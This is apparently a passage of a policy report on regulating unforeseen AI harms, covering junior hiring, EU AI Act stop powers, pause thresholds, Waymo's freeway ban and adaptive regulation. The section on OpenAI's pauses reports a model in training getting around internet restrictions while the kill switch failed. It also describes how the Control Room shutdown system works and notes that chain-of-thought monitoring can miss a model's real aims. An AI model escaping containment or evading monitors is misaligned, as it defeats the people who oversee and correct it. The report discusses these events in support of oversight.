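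The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper finds no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. It remained after the researchers excluded technology firms and controlled for exposure to interest rates, but shrank when they controlled for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, and the researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal.

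Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a more sceptical conclusion from unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and then levelled off. The risk closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers accounted for these, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more.

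This is good evidence that the problem didn't begin with ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about the jobs graduates didn't get. Most graduates who have never had a job can't claim unemployment insurance, so the claims largely omit the people whom employers didn't hire. Frank and colleagues partly fill this gap with LinkedIn profiles, which show that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates. But the profiles record new jobs only up to December 2024, and the insurance data end in October 2025, before the latest AI agents.

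Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen like this before. They took the difference between its change and the change in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. On this measure, young workers' relative employment has recently fallen by about 16%, but it also fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–2009 recession, before generative AI existed. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), the underlying problem is that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy.

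The resemblance to earlier episodes doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because there has been no comparable recession this time. Meng and Chen find that the recent fall is larger than usual for periods without a downturn. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, but that doesn't seem to have happened recently. However, a second source, a national household survey, shows a fall of either 12% or 2%, depending on the method.

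In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. However, these figures would not count a graduate who took a job in a café.

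Asking employers doesn't settle whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a survey in which 41.9% of firms with steadily falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor rising. Struggling firms may be using AI to save money, or they may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

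The competing explanations do predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI does the work of junior staff | Firms cut junior hiring after adopting AI, more than similar firms that have not adopted it |
| Employers expect AI to do the work soon | Firms cut junior hiring before they adopt AI |
| High interest rates | Hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, whether or not a firm uses AI |
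| Too much hiring during the pandemic | Firms that grew most in 2021 and 2022 cut most, and the effect fades |

To tell them apart, researchers need to know when each firm adopted AI and for which tasks, along with its monthly hires, departures and unfilled vacancies by age. Meng and Chen call for much the same employer-level data. The firm-level studies they cite disagree so far. One found slower junior hiring at American firms that had adopted AI, while another found no such effect in Denmark. Employer-level data could still mislead if struggling firms adopt AI sooner. A large employer could provide better evidence by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first.

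The evidence so far supports the claim that young people are finding it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI, but it isn't enough to blame AI for 1.5 million missing jobs. A government could have avoided much of this uncertainty by recording firms' use of AI from 2022. It could also have required the labour department to collect data from employers once a set threshold was reached, such as a gap of 10% for four quarters in a row.

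### Acting when nobody has broken a rule

An employer that hires fewer trainees because it uses AI has done nothing illegal, and neither has the company that sold it the software. Most regulators can act only against someone who has broken a rule or whose product is dangerous. Article 82 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes a little further by letting authorities demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the law but still presents a risk. But they would have to show that the particular system presents a risk, which is hard when thousands of systems each contribute a little to the harm.

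Environmental law has dealt with harms that build up slowly for decades. Ireland used to require an environmental assessment for peat extraction only above a certain size. Not one peat project was assessed, although extraction had intensified and valuable bogs kept disappearing. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland could not set such thresholds without considering the cumulative effect of projects. EU rules on environmental assessment now require authorities to consider a project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects.

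An AI regulator could ask what a new hiring model would add to the effects of those already in use. But if assessors take today's conditions as the starting point, they treat earlier damage as normal. A duty to assess cumulative effects can also be weakened or withdrawn. American environmental regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider the combined effects of "individually minor but collectively significant" actions, whoever took them. The White House withdrew those regulations in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled that year that agencies need not assess the effects of separate projects that a new railway might encourage.

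Under the US Clean Water Act, officials who find that a river is too polluted calculate how much of a pollutant it can take each day and divide that amount among the sources. A factory may then have to cut its discharges even if it has always obeyed its permit. This would be hard to copy for AI, because lost skills and missing jobs have no unit as simple as a kilogram of phosphorus. The Act also has little power over pollution from scattered sources such as farms, and thousands of employers are more like those farms than like a factory.

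Some economic regulators can act on a whole market without finding anyone at fault. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market and order changes if the market's structure harms competition, even when every company has obeyed the law. The Bank of England can make all banks hold more capital when lending grows dangerously fast. A legislature could give an AI regulator a similar power, limited to broad categories of harm named in the law, such as the loss of essential skills. Companies would reasonably object to being punished for a trend they didn't cause, so the regulator should usually start by requiring them to supply data, and impose restrictions only if the evidence gets stronger.

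Governments can also choose responses that help whatever the cause. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. New jobs would help young people whether AI or interest rates had kept them out of office work. A tax on companies that replace trainees with AI would be much harder to justify without evidence that AI was responsible.

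## Preparing for an unforeseen emergency and stopping it

Governments have time to collect data and argue about causes when a harm develops slowly, but in a sudden emergency officials may have only hours. That is too short to hire experts, find out who operates a system or ask legislators for new powers. Before an emergency, officials need legal powers to stop an AI system and plans for keeping essential services going. The plans make it easier for a regulator to switch off a system, because people can manage without it for a while.

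### Preparing without a scenario

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* summarises the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), which three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Even if organisations do not know what will go wrong, they can follow the guide's advice to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and preserve their capacity to adapt.

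Reducing vulnerabilities means repairing weaknesses that many events could expose. For example, a hospital that restricts who can change patient records is safer from criminals, runaway AI agents and careless employees. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weaknesses that have lasted for decades, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery. The list is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in stressing what other organisations should fix.

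AI developers can limit how far harm from an unforeseen fault spreads by releasing model updates gradually. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and many needed manual repair. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of its customers, most of the others would never have received it.

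To stay able to adapt, an organisation needs something to switch to, such as a second supplier, an older version of the software or staff who remember how to do the job themselves.

Nuclear regulators have worked out this kind of preparation in detail. Engineers design a power plant to withstand a list of specified accidents, called its design basis. The tsunami that hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was more than twice as high as the one the plant was designed to withstand. It disabled almost all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. One generator cooled by air instead of seawater kept working, and operators used it to save two other reactors.

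In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing all their normal and emergency AC power, as well as their usual access to cooling water. The order covered any external event more severe than a plant was designed to withstand, not only higher tsunamis. Plants have to cope first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally with equipment from elsewhere. The industry opened depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can supply any American plant within 24 hours. In 2019 the commission made the order a permanent rule.

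An AI regulator could likewise order hospitals and electricity companies to plan for a three-day loss of every AI system they use, without specifying the cause. The same plan would cover a cyberattack, a bad update, a supplier's bankruptcy and the regulator's own order to switch a system off. It would be harder to write than the nuclear one because nuclear engineers know they have to keep the fuel cool, while each organisation that uses AI has to work out for itself what it can't do without.

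The nuclear rule also has a gap, because it requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against hazards like those in their original design basis. A larger flood could carry away the pumps needed to respond to it. A draft would have required protection against newly calculated floods and earthquakes, but the commissioners removed this requirement by three votes to two.

Organisations also need to practise their emergency plans. North American electricity companies have held a joint exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011 to practise responding to simulated attacks on the grid. In an AI exercise for unforeseen harm, the organisers should keep the cause secret. They might tell participants only that hospitals in three cities were reporting wrong prescriptions. Participants would then have to find out which model the hospitals shared and who could switch it off at 2 a.m.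 on a Sunday, while the organisers timed each step.

The agency in charge needs staff who can read a model's logs and question a developer's explanation. If the only people who understand a system work for the company that built it, that company in effect decides whether there is an emergency.

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, sets out five principles of "algorithmic preparedness" for people who write AI regulations:

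- **Anticipation:** act before large-scale harm has occurred.
- **Diversification:** use several different regulatory methods, so that one mistake does not defeat them all.
- **Scalability:** build capacity that can grow as quickly as the use of AI.
- **Experimentation:** keep trying new ways to regulate.
- **Recalibrating risk:** give the worst outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits.

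Of these principles, anticipation is the hardest to apply to a harm nobody has identified. Diversification and scalability are more useful in an emergency. For example, an agency that normally investigates three incidents a month could arrange in advance to borrow staff from universities and other regulators if thirty occur at once. But the principles are very general and don't specify who should be able to stop a system or on what evidence.

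### Four powers

A regulator should be able to demand information, restrict one use of a system, suspend the whole system, and withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops a company from supplying a product to anyone new, while a recall also takes it back from existing customers. The table gives one workable design, with illustrative time limits.

| Power | Trigger | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal | Restart |
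|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order information | A credible report of danger | A stated reason for each request | Answer within 24 hours | A court can narrow the request | Not needed |
| Restrict one use | A serious incident or repeated near misses | Records linking the danger to that use | 30 days, renewable | Hearing within 10 days | An independent test shows that the fix works |
| Suspend | Serious harm could occur before an investigation ends | Reasonable grounds, even if the cause is unknown | 7 days, longer only with a court's approval | Hearing within 3 days | Service returns in stages, with extra monitoring |
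| Withdraw or recall | Milder measures have failed or could not work | A full evaluation | None | Full appeal | The company applies again, as for a new product |

A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a recall because it ends within days unless the regulator can justify extending it. The regulator should not have to prove what caused the harm until it considers a recall, since the cause may still be unknown. An appeal should not automatically lift an order, or a company could keep a dangerous system running by appealing.

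In the earlier example of the drug shortage, the regulator would first find out from the wholesalers who had placed the orders, and from the software companies which model their assistants used. It could then limit each automated order to a week's supply. If that failed, it could suspend automated ordering, and pharmacists would order by phone. A recall would make sense only if nobody could find a way to stop the assistants from all buying at once.

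### The powers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains versions of most of these powers. Under Article 79, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply with the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The measure counts as justified unless another country's authority or the European Commission objects within three months.

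The authority can set a deadline much shorter than 15 days. But it must first complete its evaluation and find a breach, and a sudden emergency may be over by then.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. After an evaluation, the authority must require the company to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. The Commission then reviews the decision. Article 82 is the Act's most useful provision against unforeseen harm from a high-risk system, because a company can't defend itself by showing that it followed every rule.

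Article 82 still leaves a large gap. It applies only to high-risk systems, and most duties for those don't begin until December 2027 or later. The pharmacies' ordering assistant was neither high-risk nor in breach of the Act, so neither article would clearly allow an authority to stop it. The authority might be able to use the EU's general market surveillance law, which requires it to have a product withdrawn or recalled if the product poses a serious risk and nothing else would remove that risk.

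That law also requires an authority to give exact reasons for its order and tell the company how to appeal. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the order is issued, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. Neither Article 79 nor Article 82 sets out a test for letting a banned system return.

The Commission holds the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and "request" that the provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a "concrete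 identifiable risk". Both standards suit a danger that has already begun to appear, but the Act does not explicitly allow the Commission to suspend a model for a few days while it finds out what is wrong.

The United States has fewer legal provisions for an AI emergency. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but SB 53, which the state passed instead, has no such requirement. Forkast reported in August 2026 that a federal Kill Switch Act was before Congress.

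### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause would cost 10 million euros and would avert a loss of 500 million if the feared harm is real. The pause is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 10/500, or 2%. If the pause averts only part of the loss, the threshold rises:

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of harm, $C$ is the cost of the pause, $L$ is the loss without a pause, and $e$ is the share of that loss that the pause would avert.

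| Share of the loss averted | Pause once the probability exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |

A pause may avert only part of the loss if the regulator acts late, users switch to a similar system, or the company restarts without fixing the fault. In this example, a pause that averts less than 2% of the loss is never worthwhile.

Suppose the regulator could instead restrict only the riskiest use, at a cost of 1 million, and avert 400 million of the loss. The restriction is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 0.25%. A full pause would cost 9 million more and avert another 100 million, so the regulator should choose it only above 9%. If a full pause were the only option, the regulator would have to leave everything running below 2% and stop everything above it.

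Backups matter even more. If hospitals had no substitute for the system, a pause might cause another 200 million in damage, raising its cost to 210 million and the threshold to 42%. A tested backup would bring the threshold back to 2%.

Once the first sign of an unforeseen harm appears, the regulator only has to judge whether the harm's probability is above the threshold, which doesn't require a precise figure. Several unexplained deaths among a system's users would usually be enough to conclude that the probability is above a threshold of 2%.

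A low threshold also means many false alarms. If a regulator paused systems whenever the probability of harm was exactly 2%, about 49 out of 50 pauses would prove unnecessary, although the policy would break even. Officials will hesitate to use the power if each false alarm counts against them, so the law should base any review of their decisions on the evidence they had at the time.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

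Stock exchanges avoid some of this hesitation by halting trading automatically. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell suddenly and was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most of the sudden fall reversed within about 20 minutes. Exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger them. A different automatic mechanism stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then stabilised and began to recover.

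American regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for the whole market. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops again if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. Late in the day, only the 20% limit applies. The exchanges don't need to know why prices are falling, so the mechanism is suitable for unforeseen events.

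Market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and that traders had not rushed to sell before a halt. Prices kept falling for several more days, but the breakers only give people time to think.

Trading halts have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 the rules for halting trading in individual shares caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and closure for the day after a 7% move. The thresholds were so close together that the first halt encouraged people to sell before the second. On the fourth trading day the market closed after less than half an hour, and the regulator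 abandoned the scheme.

Wholesalers could use a similar rule for medicines. If automated orders for a drug reached five times their usual level within an hour, wholesalers would stop accepting them until a person had reviewed them. This would have limited the drug shortage even though nobody had thought of its cause. An exchange can see every trade and reopen in minutes, but few AI harms produce a single number that somebody can watch in real time. Ordering assistants that had information about the limit might also buy early to avoid it, as Chinese investors sold early.

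### Waymo and the California freeways

California's restriction of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a good example of stopping one use. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction, and began gradually bringing them back on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

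The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that the freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November.

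California's order banning Waymo from freeways has no end date and stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

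Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV acted on near misses. It also confined the order to the roads where the danger had appeared. This limited the order's drawbacks, including any harm to safety if passengers switched to a worse driver. The first restart was the weak point. Earlier restrictions and corrective measures had not solved the problem, so it would have been better to test the cars in realistic construction zones, with independent observers, before they carried passengers on freeways again.

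California has used broader and narrower powers too. In October 2023, the DMV suspended another robotaxi company, Cruise, from both carrying the public and testing without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a narrower power, a rule for closing an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident. Cars already inside must leave, and no others may enter. Firefighters can then keep the cars away from a gas leak, for example, without anyone having to show that the cars are faulty.

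### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were voluntary. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each job separately before deciding whether it could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and it gave safety research priority when moving work to more secure systems.

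The second pause came after the new precautions failed. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch also failed.

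OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed with tighter security and no internet access for training its most advanced models.

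In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model. To stop the job, the system marks its identification number, and the next request fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, it rejects all requests by default. It covers all research jobs involving OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements.

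The 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring should produce an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In the slowest case, the 35 seconds would be only about 1% of the total time. The monitoring system can now pause some jobs itself, which is much faster if it recognises the danger. But it relies partly on models' written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this does not always reflect a model's real aims. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a program it has already started on somebody else's computer.

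The rule for unresolved alerts is still a good one, because staff have to justify continuing rather than pausing. But it takes considerable computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

No regulator had to approve the restart, and other companies may decide differently about pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again, and that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

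### Copies, dependence and abuse

All these powers depend on somebody still being able to switch the system off. A company can't switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded. A regulator can ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but this won't affect people who run the model on their own computers. If such measures averted just 5% of the loss in the earlier example, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 40%. The main decision therefore has to come before release. A developer could first offer a model only through its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off, and allow downloads after several months without serious trouble. Theft creates the same problem even if the developer never releases the model, which is one reason to require strong security.

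When people depend on an AI system, a power to stop it can be unusable even if the shutdown itself works. Control Room can safely refuse all requests when it fails because a research job can wait, but a system that manages intensive care beds can't simply stop. Its operators may need to return to an earlier version, keep a reduced service or hand decisions to staff, and they need to decide which in advance. A regulator could require the operator of any essential service to show once a year that the service can run for a day without its AI system. The test would be inconvenient, but a regulator will hesitate to rely on a backup it has never seen work.

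Governments can also use emergency powers against their opponents, as Winter and Bullock feared. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A government that can suspend any AI system could shut down a popular chatbot before an election and call it a safety measure.

The danger of emergency powers is a reason to limit them, but a government without them may improvise under pressure, with fewer safeguards. The law can restrict their use to cases of physical danger, serious economic damage or the failure of essential services, and exclude the content of lawful speech. It can also require the regulator to publish its reasons for using them, after a short delay if security requires one.

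Expiry dates help only if renewal is difficult. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Officials who order a suspension should therefore need approval from a court or legislature to extend it.

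## Revising the rules as evidence arrives

An emergency order can stop a dangerous system for a few days or weeks, but if the danger lasts longer, somebody has to change the rules. Legislators can prepare by deciding in advance who will revise a rule, when, and on what evidence, an approach lawyers call *adaptive regulation*. It suits harms that nobody has identified, because the need for a rule often becomes clear only after people have used a technology for a while. But each revision is also a chance to weaken protections that already work.

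### Adaptive regulation

Many laws stay the same regardless of what happens after they are passed. *Adaptive Regulation*, by the legal scholar Schrepel, opens with a 2006 dinner speech in which the comedian Stephen Colbert praised President George W. Bush for similar steadiness, because he believed the same thing on Wednesday as on Monday, no matter what happened on Tuesday.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. It gives four reasons such technologies are hard to regulate: officials start with little information, the technology keeps changing, its effects may be extreme, and people react to the rules.

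Scheduled reviews help with the lack of information by setting a date for officials to compare what a rule has achieved with what they expected. Because the technology keeps changing, the paper also recommends updating rules in steps, with each revision building on the last. For example, a regulator could let a medical chatbot advise people on colds and allergies for a year, study its mistakes, and only then decide whether it may advise on prescriptions.

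How often to revise a rule depends on how quickly it goes out of date. Suppose each revision costs $R$, including what companies spend on adapting, and the yearly cost of an outdated rule grows by $a$ for each year since the last revision. If officials revise the rule every $T$ years, the average yearly cost is

$$\frac{R}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest when}\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{a}}$$

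If a revision costs 8 million euros and the annual cost of keeping an outdated rule grows by 4 million euros each year, it is cheapest to revise the rule every two years. If that annual cost grows by 16 million each year, it is cheapest to revise every year, at an average total cost of 16 million a year, compared with 34 million for revising every four years. This calculation assumes that officials notice what has gone wrong, but they may not if the harm is slow.

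For extreme effects, the paper recommends scenario planning, in which officials describe possible disasters and work out how they would respond. Officials can also use the exercise to test the revision process, for instance by asking who could change a rule, and how quickly, if a system killed 200 people next month.

People also react to rules, sometimes by evading them. In 1989 Mexico City banned each car from the roads for one weekday a week. Some households bought a second car, often an old one, and the economist Lucas Davis later found no evidence that the air had improved. The paper therefore recommends that regulators plan for coping with a harm as well as preventing it.

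### Who can change what

The table compares several tools legislators can use to revise rules, with examples from the EU's AI Act where it has them.

| Tool | Who can change what | How fast | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | The Commission reports on the lists of bans and high-risk uses, and can propose changes | A report every year, then months or years of legislation | Parliament and the member states vote on any new law |
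| Delegated power | The Commission changes the list of high-risk uses | Three to six months after it adopts the change | Parliament or the member states can block it |
| Expiry date | Legislators renew a rule or let it lapse | On a fixed date | A new vote |
| Trigger | A rule starts or tightens after an observation that legislators chose in advance | Days to months | An independent body can check the measurement |
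| Technical standards | Standards bodies write the details of a general duty | Often years | The Commission decides whether a standard counts as proof of compliance |
| Licensed private regulators | Private firms change their methods, while the government sets the goals | Possibly weeks | The government can withdraw a licence |

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses once a year. The Commission has to consider adding new areas to the high-risk list less often, first by August 2028 and then every four years. The first review of the entire Act is due by August 2029.

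The Commission can use its delegated power to add a high-risk use without new legislation, but only if the use falls within one of eight listed areas and is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The pharmacies' ordering assistant does not clearly fit any of these areas. The Commission also cannot use this power to ban anything.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act. Under it, either Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a delegated change within three months, and either can extend this period to six. Either can also revoke the power to make such changes at any time. The power lasts five years and is renewed automatically unless one of them objects.

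The amendments delayed this power too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the provision that contains it takes effect in December 2027, along with the first of the postponed high-risk duties. The first five-year term began in August 2024, so the Commission can use the power for only about the last 20 months of that term.

Expiry dates force legislators to review a rule, but they often just renew it. In 2021 the EU temporarily exempted messaging services from some privacy rules so that they could search for child abuse material. Legislators extended the exemption from August 2024 to April 2026, and then drew up the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). An expiry date suits an exemption or an emergency restriction better than a minimum safety limit, because opponents of the limit could remove it just by delaying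 a vote.

Triggers are faster, but companies can aim to stay just below them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act, and will need to if developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

### Regulatory markets

Governments often leave technical details to standards bodies because their own officials lack the expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023) object in *Regulatory Markets* that many of these details involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency, and that standards bodies do not answer to voters.

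They propose that governments set outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might require "reasonably low" accident rates for self-driving cars, for example, and carmakers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Private regulators would compete to develop better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The regulators could change their methods without waiting for legislators, and could operate in many countries with a licence from each.

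The main weakness is that companies would choose and pay their own regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A government could reduce this problem by assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund. In Gujarat, India, researchers tested a similar reform on environmental auditors, along with random checks on their work. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Hadfield was also affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, and both companies might have to buy these services.

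A private regulator will also do little about unidentified harms if the government sets narrow outcomes for it. A regulator required only to reduce fraud has no reason to check whether a banking assistant makes customers worse at managing money. A broader outcome, such as no serious financial harm to customers, would give it a reason to check, but inspectors would find it harder to judge whether the regulator had succeeded.

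Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registration as a way for governments to gather the evidence they need to revise rules. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. Hadfield and two colleagues first suggested in 2023 that registration begin just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They expected to move the threshold because it marked where officials' knowledge of the models ended, rather than where danger began. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. Officials could also compare companies' disclosures to see what any one company had missed, as with the search reports under the EU Code.

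### How the EU banned "nudification" apps

The EU's new ban on apps that digitally undress people shows how a legislature adds a harm that its original list left out.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nudification apps appear |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban on them |
| May 2025 | Most member states that the Commission consults see no need for new bans |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, again without this ban |
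| Late December 2025 | The chatbot Grok gains an image-editing feature, and users make sexual images of real people |
| Early February 2026 | Spain, France, Ireland, Slovenia and other countries support a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's first annual review reports a possible gap in the law |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments come into force |
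| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |
| 8 January 2027 | Consultation on the draft guidelines closes |

The ban took about 11 months from the Grok scandal, which is fast for EU legislation, but about seven years from the first apps.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review, examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from an OECD database built mostly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the EU AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% needed closer study. Among the latter were systems that produced sexual images of real people, including children, and this evidence predated the scandal over such systems. The Act already banned some kinds of manipulation, but the bans did not apply because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

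*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, identifies another gap. Existing rules such as the Digital Services Act dealt mainly with how platforms spread these images rather than how people create them.

Political pressure determined the timing. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that users of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, began making sexual images of women and girls within days of the new feature's release. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, says the scandal led a growing group of governments to want a ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led Parliament's work on the amendments. The Digital Policy Alert's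 *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* shows that negotiators agreed on the package 13 days before the Commission published its review.

The ban applies to realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and to child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to create this material. It also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to create the material without significant technical changes. Companies must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Companies will therefore have to improve their safeguards as technology advances, even if the regulation is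 not amended again.

This is a well-designed rule for one harm, but the next unlisted harm will need new legislation. The Commission also marked AI companions, mental-health chatbots and systems for financial fraud for further monitoring.

The Commission's annual review is more likely to pick up harms that make the news than those that don't. When one member state asked about AI for personalised learning, the Commission concluded that systems for independent study mostly don't pose a comparable risk, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. But a slow loss of skill would produce no incidents, so the review also needs long-term measurements.

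### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

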